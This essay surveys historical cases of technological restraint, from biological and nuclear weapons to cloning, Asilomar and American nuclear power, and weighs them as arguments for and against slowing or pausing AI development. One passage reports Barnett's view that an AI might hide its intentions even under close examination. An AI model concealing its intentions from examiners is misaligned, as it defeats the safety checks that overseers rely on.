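# Historical cases of technological restraint cited for and against slowing AI

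## The argument that past restraint shows AI can be slowed

People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) point to technologies that looked feasible and useful but that governments or scientists banned, paused or gave up. They are responding to a view held by many people who build or write about AI, that no one can hold back a valuable technology for long. On this view, if one company or government declines to develop it, a competitor will, so an attempt to slow AI would at most change who gets there first.

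People who make this argument most often cite five cases. Most of the states that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme abandoned it. Governments renounced a whole class of weapon in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Molecular biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms) in 1974, and replaced the halt with safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California the next year. Many countries prohibit reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby that is a genetic copy of an existing person, and no one has credibly shown that such a baby exists. Many also prohibit germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that children inherit the change, and a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist who in 2018 announced the first edited babies.

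In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas uses "technological restraint" to mean a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology that someone could pursue. A delay is weaker because it only means that the technology arrives later than it could have, whether or not anyone intended that. A moratorium is a temporary stop that the people concerned agree to or a government imposes. Asilomar ended a moratorium, while the bans on cloning are restraint, at least so far. An argument is weaker than it seems if it switches between these categories without saying so.

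Whether AI can be slowed is also a separate question from whether it should be. Maas mainly addresses the first and acknowledges that restraint may turn out to be undesirable. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that society has a considerable chance of imposing an open-ended de facto ban on AI development, and treats that prospect as a worry. It cites restrictions on altering human genomes as a warning, because it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them.

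The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no specific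 incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the same delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Amodei's view and this estimate can both be right, because a company can lose six weeks on one model while its other research and that of other companies continues.

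### From relinquishment to the pause letter

The historical argument long predates these events. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on the dangers of emerging technologies, including AI. Joy thought that no shield against those dangers would work and that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", meaning limits on the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He linked this to twentieth-century arms control over nuclear and biological weapons. Maas considers parts of Joy's account of the risks outdated but thinks the question Joy raised is still open and neglected. Joy's precedents are limited as a guide to AI because they are weapons, while the pressure to build AI comes largely from people who expect to sell it.

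In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts considers examples well beyond weapons. She addresses people who already worry that AI might cause human extinction. In her experience, they dismissed slowing AI down as absurdly ambitious while spending years on technical problems that were at least as hard. She disputes the idea that technology follows a fixed path and that trying to avoid any part of it would be futile and extreme.

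Grace first argues that people leave many possible machines unbuilt because they are worthless. If an AI system would probably destroy the world when asked to do a task, it is worthless to its makers too, and they have no deep economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. Grace accepts that this does not settle the matter, because decision-makers may be wrong about the danger or may personally gain from the technology before the harm occurs. She therefore turns to technologies that do have value.

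Grace lists technologies and areas of research that she guesses have substantial economic value and in which progress or uptake has been drastically slower than it could have been because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her first example is medical research. She says the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, the development of recreational drugs, recombinant DNA, several kinds of weapon, and much of the science of human beings. In that last area, she reports that ethics and data-protection rules accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort of running one innocuous survey.

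Among the listed cases, human reproduction is the strongest evidence against the idea of an unstoppable race. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, and Grace observes that they hold back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks the technology would make a country more competitive. If competition reliably overrode scruples, one would expect at least a few governments to have pursued it seriously.

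Grace adds that small obstacles can stall even technologies nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She reasons that if the prospect of saving those lives was not enough to speed up penicillin's development, the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. She suspects that people tend to treat every such force as unlimited, and so assume that a stop that cannot last forever will not last at all.

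This list is good evidence that caution can delay a valuable technology by years or decades, but weaker evidence that caution can stop one. Nuclear power is on the list, yet it supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Grace compiled the list quickly and has doubts about it, including whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belong there, since they may not be very useful. She makes the fairly modest claim that deliberately slowing a technology out of caution is common and does not require a world government. Funders can move their money, governments can restrict compute (the specialised chips and processing power that AI needs), and laboratories can agree in advance on when to pause. She cites the physicist Leó Szilárd, who arranged with colleagues in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from circulating so that it would not help Germany.

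Three months later, the argument reached a much larger audience through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that collected more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its historical case consists of one sentence, "Society has hit pause on other technologies", and a footnote with four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities) and eugenics.

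The footnote's examples are odd precedents for a six-month pause. The limits on cloning and germline modification have no end date, and eugenics is a social programme more than a technology. Asilomar fits far better, but the footnote leaves it out. The Future of Life Institute added it nine days later in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), when answering whether anyone had done something like this before. The FAQs say that scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments, then met, prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest, and that biotechnology made huge progress afterwards. This precedent supports using a moratorium to proceed safely, but not the idea that a society can do without a technology it wants, which the footnote's examples would have to show.

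Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the institute, uses the biological cases more carefully in the latest version of his argument. He wants the United States and China each to decide, for its own reasons, against building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and then to back that decision with an agreement and ways to check on each other. As precedent, he says that armed forces have not raised armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. But he stresses that they chose this themselves and nobody prevented them. He concedes that others do not have a great record of stopping a major power from getting a technology it strongly wants.

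Given that concession, the precedent helps his case only if governments come to see superintelligence as something they do not want, so Aguirre spends much of his effort arguing that it would take power away from whoever built it. The example is also weak because an army of clones would take most of two decades to grow up, so a general could reject the idea without having any moral objection to cloning.

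### Maas's catalogue of paths not taken

Maas assembled the largest body of cases before the pause letter made the subject popular. His essay appeared on 9 August 2022, four months before Grace's. The philosopher John Danaher (2023) interviewed Maas about the same research in *Can we pause AI Development?*, a podcast episode released on 6 June 2023.

In comments on an online forum, Maas put his working list at about 160 candidate cases, including restraint chosen by one party, coordinated among several, or imposed by outsiders. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it might transfer to artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and called these ratings subjective. He also wrote that many of the cases needed much further analysis, so the list should not be cited as 160 proven instances of restraint.

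The Verfassungsblog essay divides a sample of these cases into two groups. One consists of delays, some centuries long, that mostly happened without anyone trying to block the technology. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, seemingly because no one had noticed the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet intercontinental missile force. The group also includes the 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, although that was deliberate policy.

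The other group consists of technologies that people envisaged and then deliberately dropped. Edward Teller, the American physicist, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust". Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The group also includes civilian projects, such as French hovertrains and OGAS, a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled.

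AI itself appears in both groups. Maas suggests that early funding and hardware favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and that this may have set back neural networks, the basis of today's systems, by decades. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more applied computing. Neither setback lasted, so these cases are evidence that AI can be delayed, which is useful to someone who wants more time, but they are no evidence that it can be prevented.

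It can be disputed how many of the other cases involve a real choice. Maas says that early electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and declined for cultural reasons, as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader of the essay found this deeply implausible and offered a simpler explanation, that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until recent advances in lithium-ion cells. Another reader replied that the two kinds of cause cannot be separated. In this reader's view, electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand-cranking, and investment might have improved the batteries sooner if more people had valued the cars' cleanliness. The first reader still disagreed, noting that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and asked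 for a comparable number for the effect of culture.

The objection is the stronger argument here. A product that loses to a superior rival is an ordinary commercial failure rather than a case of restraint. The same may be true of several other entries, including nuclear-powered aircraft, for which Maas names cost as one of the causes. He acknowledges that it can be hard to establish exactly why people gave a technology up. In some cases they apparently thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others the cause seems to have been political instability, institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". Anyone hoping to slow AI on safety grounds most needs those cases, and they are a small part of the 160.

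Maas nonetheless thinks that people underestimate how common restraint has been. They remember new weapons and failed treaties, while a device that nobody built is at most a footnote. When a state turned down a powerful technology because of its risks or cost, later observers also tend to assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise the state would have raced to build it. These are fair points, but they don't show how often restraint happens. Technologies dropped because they were bad ideas are forgotten as readily as those dropped because they were dangerous, and a list compiled by searching for restraint leaves out the times when people wanted a technology and went ahead. Maas's judgement that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict, and better than people expected at the time, therefore has to rest on individual cases.

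Maas argues for little more than a correction to pessimism about restraint. Forecasts about AI usually start from its particulars, such as the money and military advantage at stake, and he wants forecasters to consider the longer history of technology as well. Developers and governments dropped technologies on their own more readily when the route to a working product was long, uncertain and without profit along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. But he finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI, and he thinks AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. He concludes that the history provides no blueprint for a reliable policy. He keeps restraint as a fallback, and the measures he proposes for lawyers are mostly indirect, such as changing how policymakers perceive AI or steering investment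 towards different hardware.

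## The argument that AI differs from the technologies that were held back

People who doubt that AI can be slowed mostly accept that societies have held back other technologies, but they argue that AI differs in ways that make those cases weaker evidence that it could be held back too. They say that AI is worth far more, that companies have already committed to building it, that rival states could not check whether the others had stopped, and that a lasting ban would need oppressive enforcement.

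Some people who recognise how hard it is to restrain AI would still like it to slow down. In January 2026, eight months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that AI could generate "literally trillions of dollars per year" and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

### What the technology is worth

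During a debate about an AI pause on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter claimed that in the last 150 years no one had effectively banned a very powerful technology that was profitable or militarily useful in the short term, and offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could find a counterexample. Another participant answered with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs had a huge range of uses, and industry had to replace them with something more expensive. The participant also cited human cloning, but conceded that neither example was exactly what the commenter had in mind.

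CFCs are a counterexample to the claim if "powerful" only means useful and profitable. But governments banned one way of cooling refrigerators and left the benefit largely intact, so the closest equivalent would be a ban on dangerous AI designs that left safer ones on sale. The participant who cited CFCs wanted something like this, a moratorium on untested systems that are unsafe by default, and considered it much less drastic than giving up AI.

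Substitutes are also central to the most developed version of the value argument, which comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that a country can easily restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for nearly the same price. They think the real test is a technology that nothing else can replace, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them. They also cite the United States' attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country a competitive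 advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

The essay concludes that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though delay may be possible. That is a large concession, because many proposals to slow AI are only for a delay. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to help speed up the inevitable.

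Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that Mechanize's thesis cannot be proved wrong. Mechanize first claims that inventions appear almost as soon as they become possible, then narrows the claim to inventions that give a decisive advantage, so anyone can dismiss an undeveloped technology as not decisive. Drago is right that this risks circular reasoning, but Mechanize could avoid it by defining a decisive technology in advance as one that has no close substitute and brings its benefits within a few years. AI would plausibly pass that test, and most of the technologies in the restraint literature would not. Drago's own example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. This is good evidence that people can steer technology by building an alternative, but they kept burning coal while they built it.

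AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, has tried to measure how much people have given up. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or harm to others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked promising ones. With this method they can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

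By April 2023, Jeffrey Heninger had finished three studies for the technological temptations project. They covered geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. His colleague Rick Korzekwa (2023) estimated in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the value at stake was hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. That is comparable to the roughly $2 trillion a year that the world then spent on defence.

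The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and by mid-century would bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. But a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little, if anything.

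Challenge trials have the same problem. AI Impacts' table *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the losses from forgoing them during the Covid-19 pandemic at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. But Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing their vaccines two months earlier, since demand was not changing that quickly. The ethics boards that approve trials had even less reason to hurry, because people blame them when a trial goes wrong but give them little credit when one goes well.

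Nuclear power is a much smaller case than Korzekwa's headline figure suggests. Heninger's nuclear study in the same series, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), supposes that the United States had moved a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear plants built under better regulation. The country would directly save about $16 billion a year, or 4 per cent of its electricity sales, and would avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and some 20,000 early deaths.

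Korzekwa's biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. Any one actor may have given up something closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, which weakens those two precedents, but he is unsure how AI compares with drug development. People have turned down enormous public benefits, but none of these studies documents a company or government turning down a private gain as large as the one AI developers expect.

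### Money already committed

In a forum exchange about cloning, Barnett also said that several well-funded companies are already trying hard to build human-level AI, and he doubted that this was ever true of cloning a person. He had read that one clone might cost tens of millions of dollars, while he expected that training a human-level AI would eventually cost about $1 million and that anyone could then copy it. He added that the chips are also sold for other purposes, such as video games, and that few people are as disgusted by chatbots as they are by cloning.

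The person he was debating replied that eugenics was also popular in polite society until the Nazis came along. A ban would at first need to cover only large concentrations of chips, so it wouldn't affect gamers. People might feel disgust once AI-controlled robots started taking their jobs.

Enthusiasm for cloning was also greater than people now remember. Dave Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* regularly presented human cloning as the future and told readers to get used to it. In June 1997 it ran an essay by Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, who called the fear of clones a form of racism. This history is a reason to distrust confident predictions of inevitability. It does not answer Barnett, because magazine essays are not evidence of investment, and no cloning industry had customers or revenue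 to lose.

AI companies earn money from each model they sell and can put it towards a more capable one. One reader of Heninger's *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023), an essay comparing AI with nuclear power, estimated that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. The reader concluded that policymakers would find it harder to win support for strict rules than they had with nuclear power. Geoengineering, by contrast, earns nothing until someone deploys it. According to AI Impacts, a taboo kept research on it to one or two papers a year before 2006, and opponents have stopped both attempts at an outdoor experiment since 2010. Korzekwa is unsure that a taboo could work in AI, where so many people have already invested their careers. Maas found that developers gave up more readily when they made no profit along the way.

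Momentum is still not decisive, since American nuclear construction stalled when the industry was established and had plants in operation. Costs fell with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, then rose as regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and gave builders fewer chances to learn. Limits on selling AI might slow its development in a similar way. Korzekwa is very uncertain about this because a company may be able to build a dangerous system while deploying very little.

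### Racing and checking

Even a company or government that would like to stop has to consider its rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 article *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* makes this objection under the heading "Why the AI race can't slow down". It quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The article describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

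People often picture the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in March 2026 that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If only your country builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a world order led by your country. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and otherwise the world order is between the other two in value.

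If the rival is going to rush, your better choice is to rush too, because getting there first lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and leads to a world you prefer. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so you would do it only if leading the world were worth the extra 40 points. Your best choice therefore depends on what the rival does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where you would rush either way.

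This depends on a country's attitude to its rival. If extinction scores 0 and a world led by your country scores 1, then on the same figures rushing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the in-between world. Restraint is therefore better if the in-between world scores more than about 0.56. If that world is halfway between one led by you and one led by the rival, restraint is better whenever the rival's world is worth more than about a ninth of yours. A government that thought life under its rival was barely better than extinction would rush anyway, and would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

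Carlsmith does not claim that the real incentives favour slowing down. A player who does not believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do, and would not want everyone to slow down together. Barnett and colleagues come close to that description, since they think full automation is desirable and want to speed it up. The example mainly counts against treating a race as inevitable. If each government assumes that the other will rush, both will, even if both would have preferred to wait.

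In a stag hunt, each side still needs to know what the other is doing, and AI development is in some ways easier to check than sceptics suggest. The most advanced chips come from a supply chain that depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Developers also rely on large data centres that use a great deal of power. Inspectors could monitor both the chip supply and the data centres using methods familiar from arms control, although Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

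Algorithms are much harder to monitor, because developing better ones requires no conspicuous buildings or rare equipment. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If the leading developer stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its compute would need to become ten times as efficient to catch up. At the estimated rate, that would take a little over three halvings, or just over two years. A project with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years. The estimate has a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the project with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

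Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because researchers also need compute for their experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed that progress up. Governments could look for hidden projects, but he thinks being highly confident of finding them would take surveillance that is itself extremely frightening. He also thinks restarting development would be a problem, because an international body would have to examine a country's most sensitive methods before approving its next system, and that country would expect its rivals to learn those methods and use them in secret projects. His best guess is that a large coalition could enforce a pause for at least a few years by controlling compute, and that a pause of decades might be impossible.

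### The price of a lasting ban

In 2023 Barnett also worried that a ban might succeed. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would legally restrict advanced AI with no predictable end, delaying its spread by more than ten years. This is compatible with what he and his colleagues wrote two years later, since they still allowed for delay.

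Barnett divides moratoria into those that people soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. His first group includes the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments and a 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research. His second includes the moratoria on cloning and germline editing, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the treaty of 1963. The nuclear test moratorium fits less well than he suggests, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident fits better, because it became part of a programme to close every plant.

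He thinks a temporary halt to AI would tend to go the same way. If companies had to prove their systems safe before releasing them, he doubts they could do so even within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Chips would also keep improving during the halt, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, and governments might keep putting off the end of the halt.

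A long ban would then become harder to enforce each year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Barnett calculates that even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress could bring the price back to where it started. Better algorithms would lower the cost of training further. Governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, and he expects a country that broke an AI ban to gain far more than a tax haven does. He therefore concludes, with some uncertainty, that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would probably take a world government with the powers of a police state. The AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely, and that if it did happen, the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

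One reader of Barnett's post objected that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives under closed autocracies. That makes oppressive government plausible, but it does not show that free countries would choose it to keep a ban on AI. It seems more likely that they would let the ban lapse, as the reader predicted.

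Heninger's reply to both Barnett and Belrose starts with American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Utilities stopped ordering them, and the United States built almost no new nuclear plants for 45 years after 1978. Elections, economic growth and progress in other industries continued, though someone who learned in 1978 that construction would nearly stop might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger expects that a similar accumulation of rules could stop AI without dramatically changing how people live.

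The American nuclear slowdown is a good answer to the claim that only tyranny can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* itself names American nuclear regulation as a model for how an AI ban could come about. But the United States stopped building reactors only at home. France produces about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India are each building ten or more reactors. The American slowdown did not depend on stopping them. Heninger argues that stopping innovation in one leading country often slows it everywhere, because clusters of expertise do not simply move abroad. Nuclear engineers, for example, still build mostly on designs that predate 1970. AI, however, has more than one such cluster, and for that reason the Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* treats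 the American nuclear decline as a warning. The article argues that the United States can halt its own data centres but "cannot declare a global timeout" that would bind China.

A more important difference is how the risk grows with the number of projects. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants about twice as bad as one, so a country that builds fewer plants has reduced its problem even if its neighbours carry on. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate. Heninger's evidence is also limited to pauses of about 50 years, and he acknowledges that there is much less for a pause of 1,000. He doubts, though, that a police state would last that long either, since any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping.

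## Whether rival states have given up weapons they wanted

Sceptics argue that a state gives up a weapon only when it sees little use for it or expects its rivals to notice any cheating. Biological and nuclear weapons are useful tests of this claim. Governments doubted the military value of biological weapons and had almost no means of checking on each other. They were sure of the military value of nuclear weapons, and they built an inspection system to stop the weapons from spreading.

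### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had stockpiled the agents of anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, promised to destroy the stockpile and limited research to defence. The United States had never before given up an entire class of weapon.

Public pressure brought the subject to Nixon's attention. In 1968 a nerve agent drifted from an army testing ground in Utah and killed thousands of sheep, and journalists and members of Congress began asking about a programme they had known almost nothing about. Scientists advising the White House, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, then argued that biological weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, and so of little military use to a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to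 keep them, but when the National Security Council met a week before the announcement, only General Earle Wheeler defended them.

Nixon's advisers faced the same public anger over chemical weapons, which had killed the sheep. But they thought these weapons were useful, and Nixon kept the stockpile. The United States did not sign a treaty giving it up until 1993. Public pressure could make the government review its weapons, but the government gave up only the ones it did not much want.

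Nixon's decision helped to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. States may still keep pathogens in types and quantities justified by vaccine work, protection or other peaceful purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose and much of the equipment has both civilian and military uses, an inspector would often have to judge what a laboratory intended. But the Convention provides no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that Russia now holds.

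The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly enlarged its programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. By the higher estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. A team led by Meselson got access to the city only after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the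 laboratory.

The Soviet Union kept a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades after promising not to have one. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of such weapons. Inspections might have shown them that it was real, as well as exposing the Soviet programme. The United States kept to its decision despite its suspicions of the Soviet Union, and this was easier because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

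In the 1990s negotiators tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention so that its parties could check whether others were complying. Their draft would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system. A working group of member states is due to hold its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and states can withdraw their agreement to individual paragraphs if the whole text fails. Iran and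 Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to legally binding verification. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Stiefel and Essix, 2026) describes a further dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and states that insist on their right to refuse exports.

Accusations of cheating continue. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reported that the US State Department believes North Korea has a national offensive biological weapons programme. *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, records that the department made a similar charge against Russia in 2005. It also records American concern about Chinese military research on toxins, and China's statement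 that it has never had an active weapons programme. Russia accuses Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Russia's defence ministry said declassified American documents showed Ukrainian laboratories studying plague, anthrax and Ebola. That research would not establish a breach, because public-health laboratories study the same diseases.

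CBW Events nonetheless credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people feared. The Convention probably helped by making these weapons disreputable and giving governments a reason not to start developing them. But the states that held back mostly had little use for the weapons, and the Soviet Union kept its own because it wanted them.

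### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contributed to this result. Non-proliferation means preventing more states from acquiring a weapon, as distinct from disarming states that already have it. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

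States had other reasons to stop. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes, and both depended on it for security. Sweden weighed the cost of a bomb against the conventional forces it could buy instead. Argentina and Brazil gave up their ambitions as civilian governments replaced military rule and relations between the two countries improved. Libya announced in December 2003, after years of sanctions, that it would give up its programme. Iraq was forced to stop. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and inspectors dismantled what remained of the programme after the Gulf War of 1991.

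Many of these states wanted a bomb, which makes nuclear weapons a better precedent for AI than biological ones. These cases also complicate the claim by Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize that nothing can replace nuclear weapons, because protection by a nuclear-armed ally was a partial replacement for South Korea. Under an equivalent offer for AI, countries that held back would get a share of the benefits and some protection against those that did not. It is harder to say who could make such an offer to the United States or China.

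Of the 31 to 38 nuclear programmes in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, ten produced a bomb. The other 21 to 28, or 68 to 74 per cent, stopped short. This is a high rate of restraint, although it includes states that only considered a programme and states that others forced to stop. But the ten states that built a bomb include all five permanent members of the Security Council. The rate for middling powers may therefore be a poor guide to the strongest states, which also lead in AI.

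Whether a rate of about 70 per cent is reassuring depends on how many actors need to hold back. With nuclear weapons, it helps if most candidates stop, but all of them have to stop if a technology would endanger everyone as soon as anyone built it. If five actors could each build such a technology, and each independently held back with probability 0.7, the probability that all five would hold back is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. For an even chance, each would need to hold back with a probability of about 87 per cent.

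States watch each other, so it is unrealistic to treat their decisions as independent. India pursued the bomb partly because China had it, and Pakistan because India did. Argentina and Brazil reassured each other and stopped together. If five actors each have a 70 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 17 per cent if they decide independently and 70 per cent if their decisions are perfectly aligned. It could also fall below 17 per cent if one actor's restraint tempted another to seize the lead. An agreement with good verification would help by linking the actors' decisions, even if it did not make any single actor more cautious.

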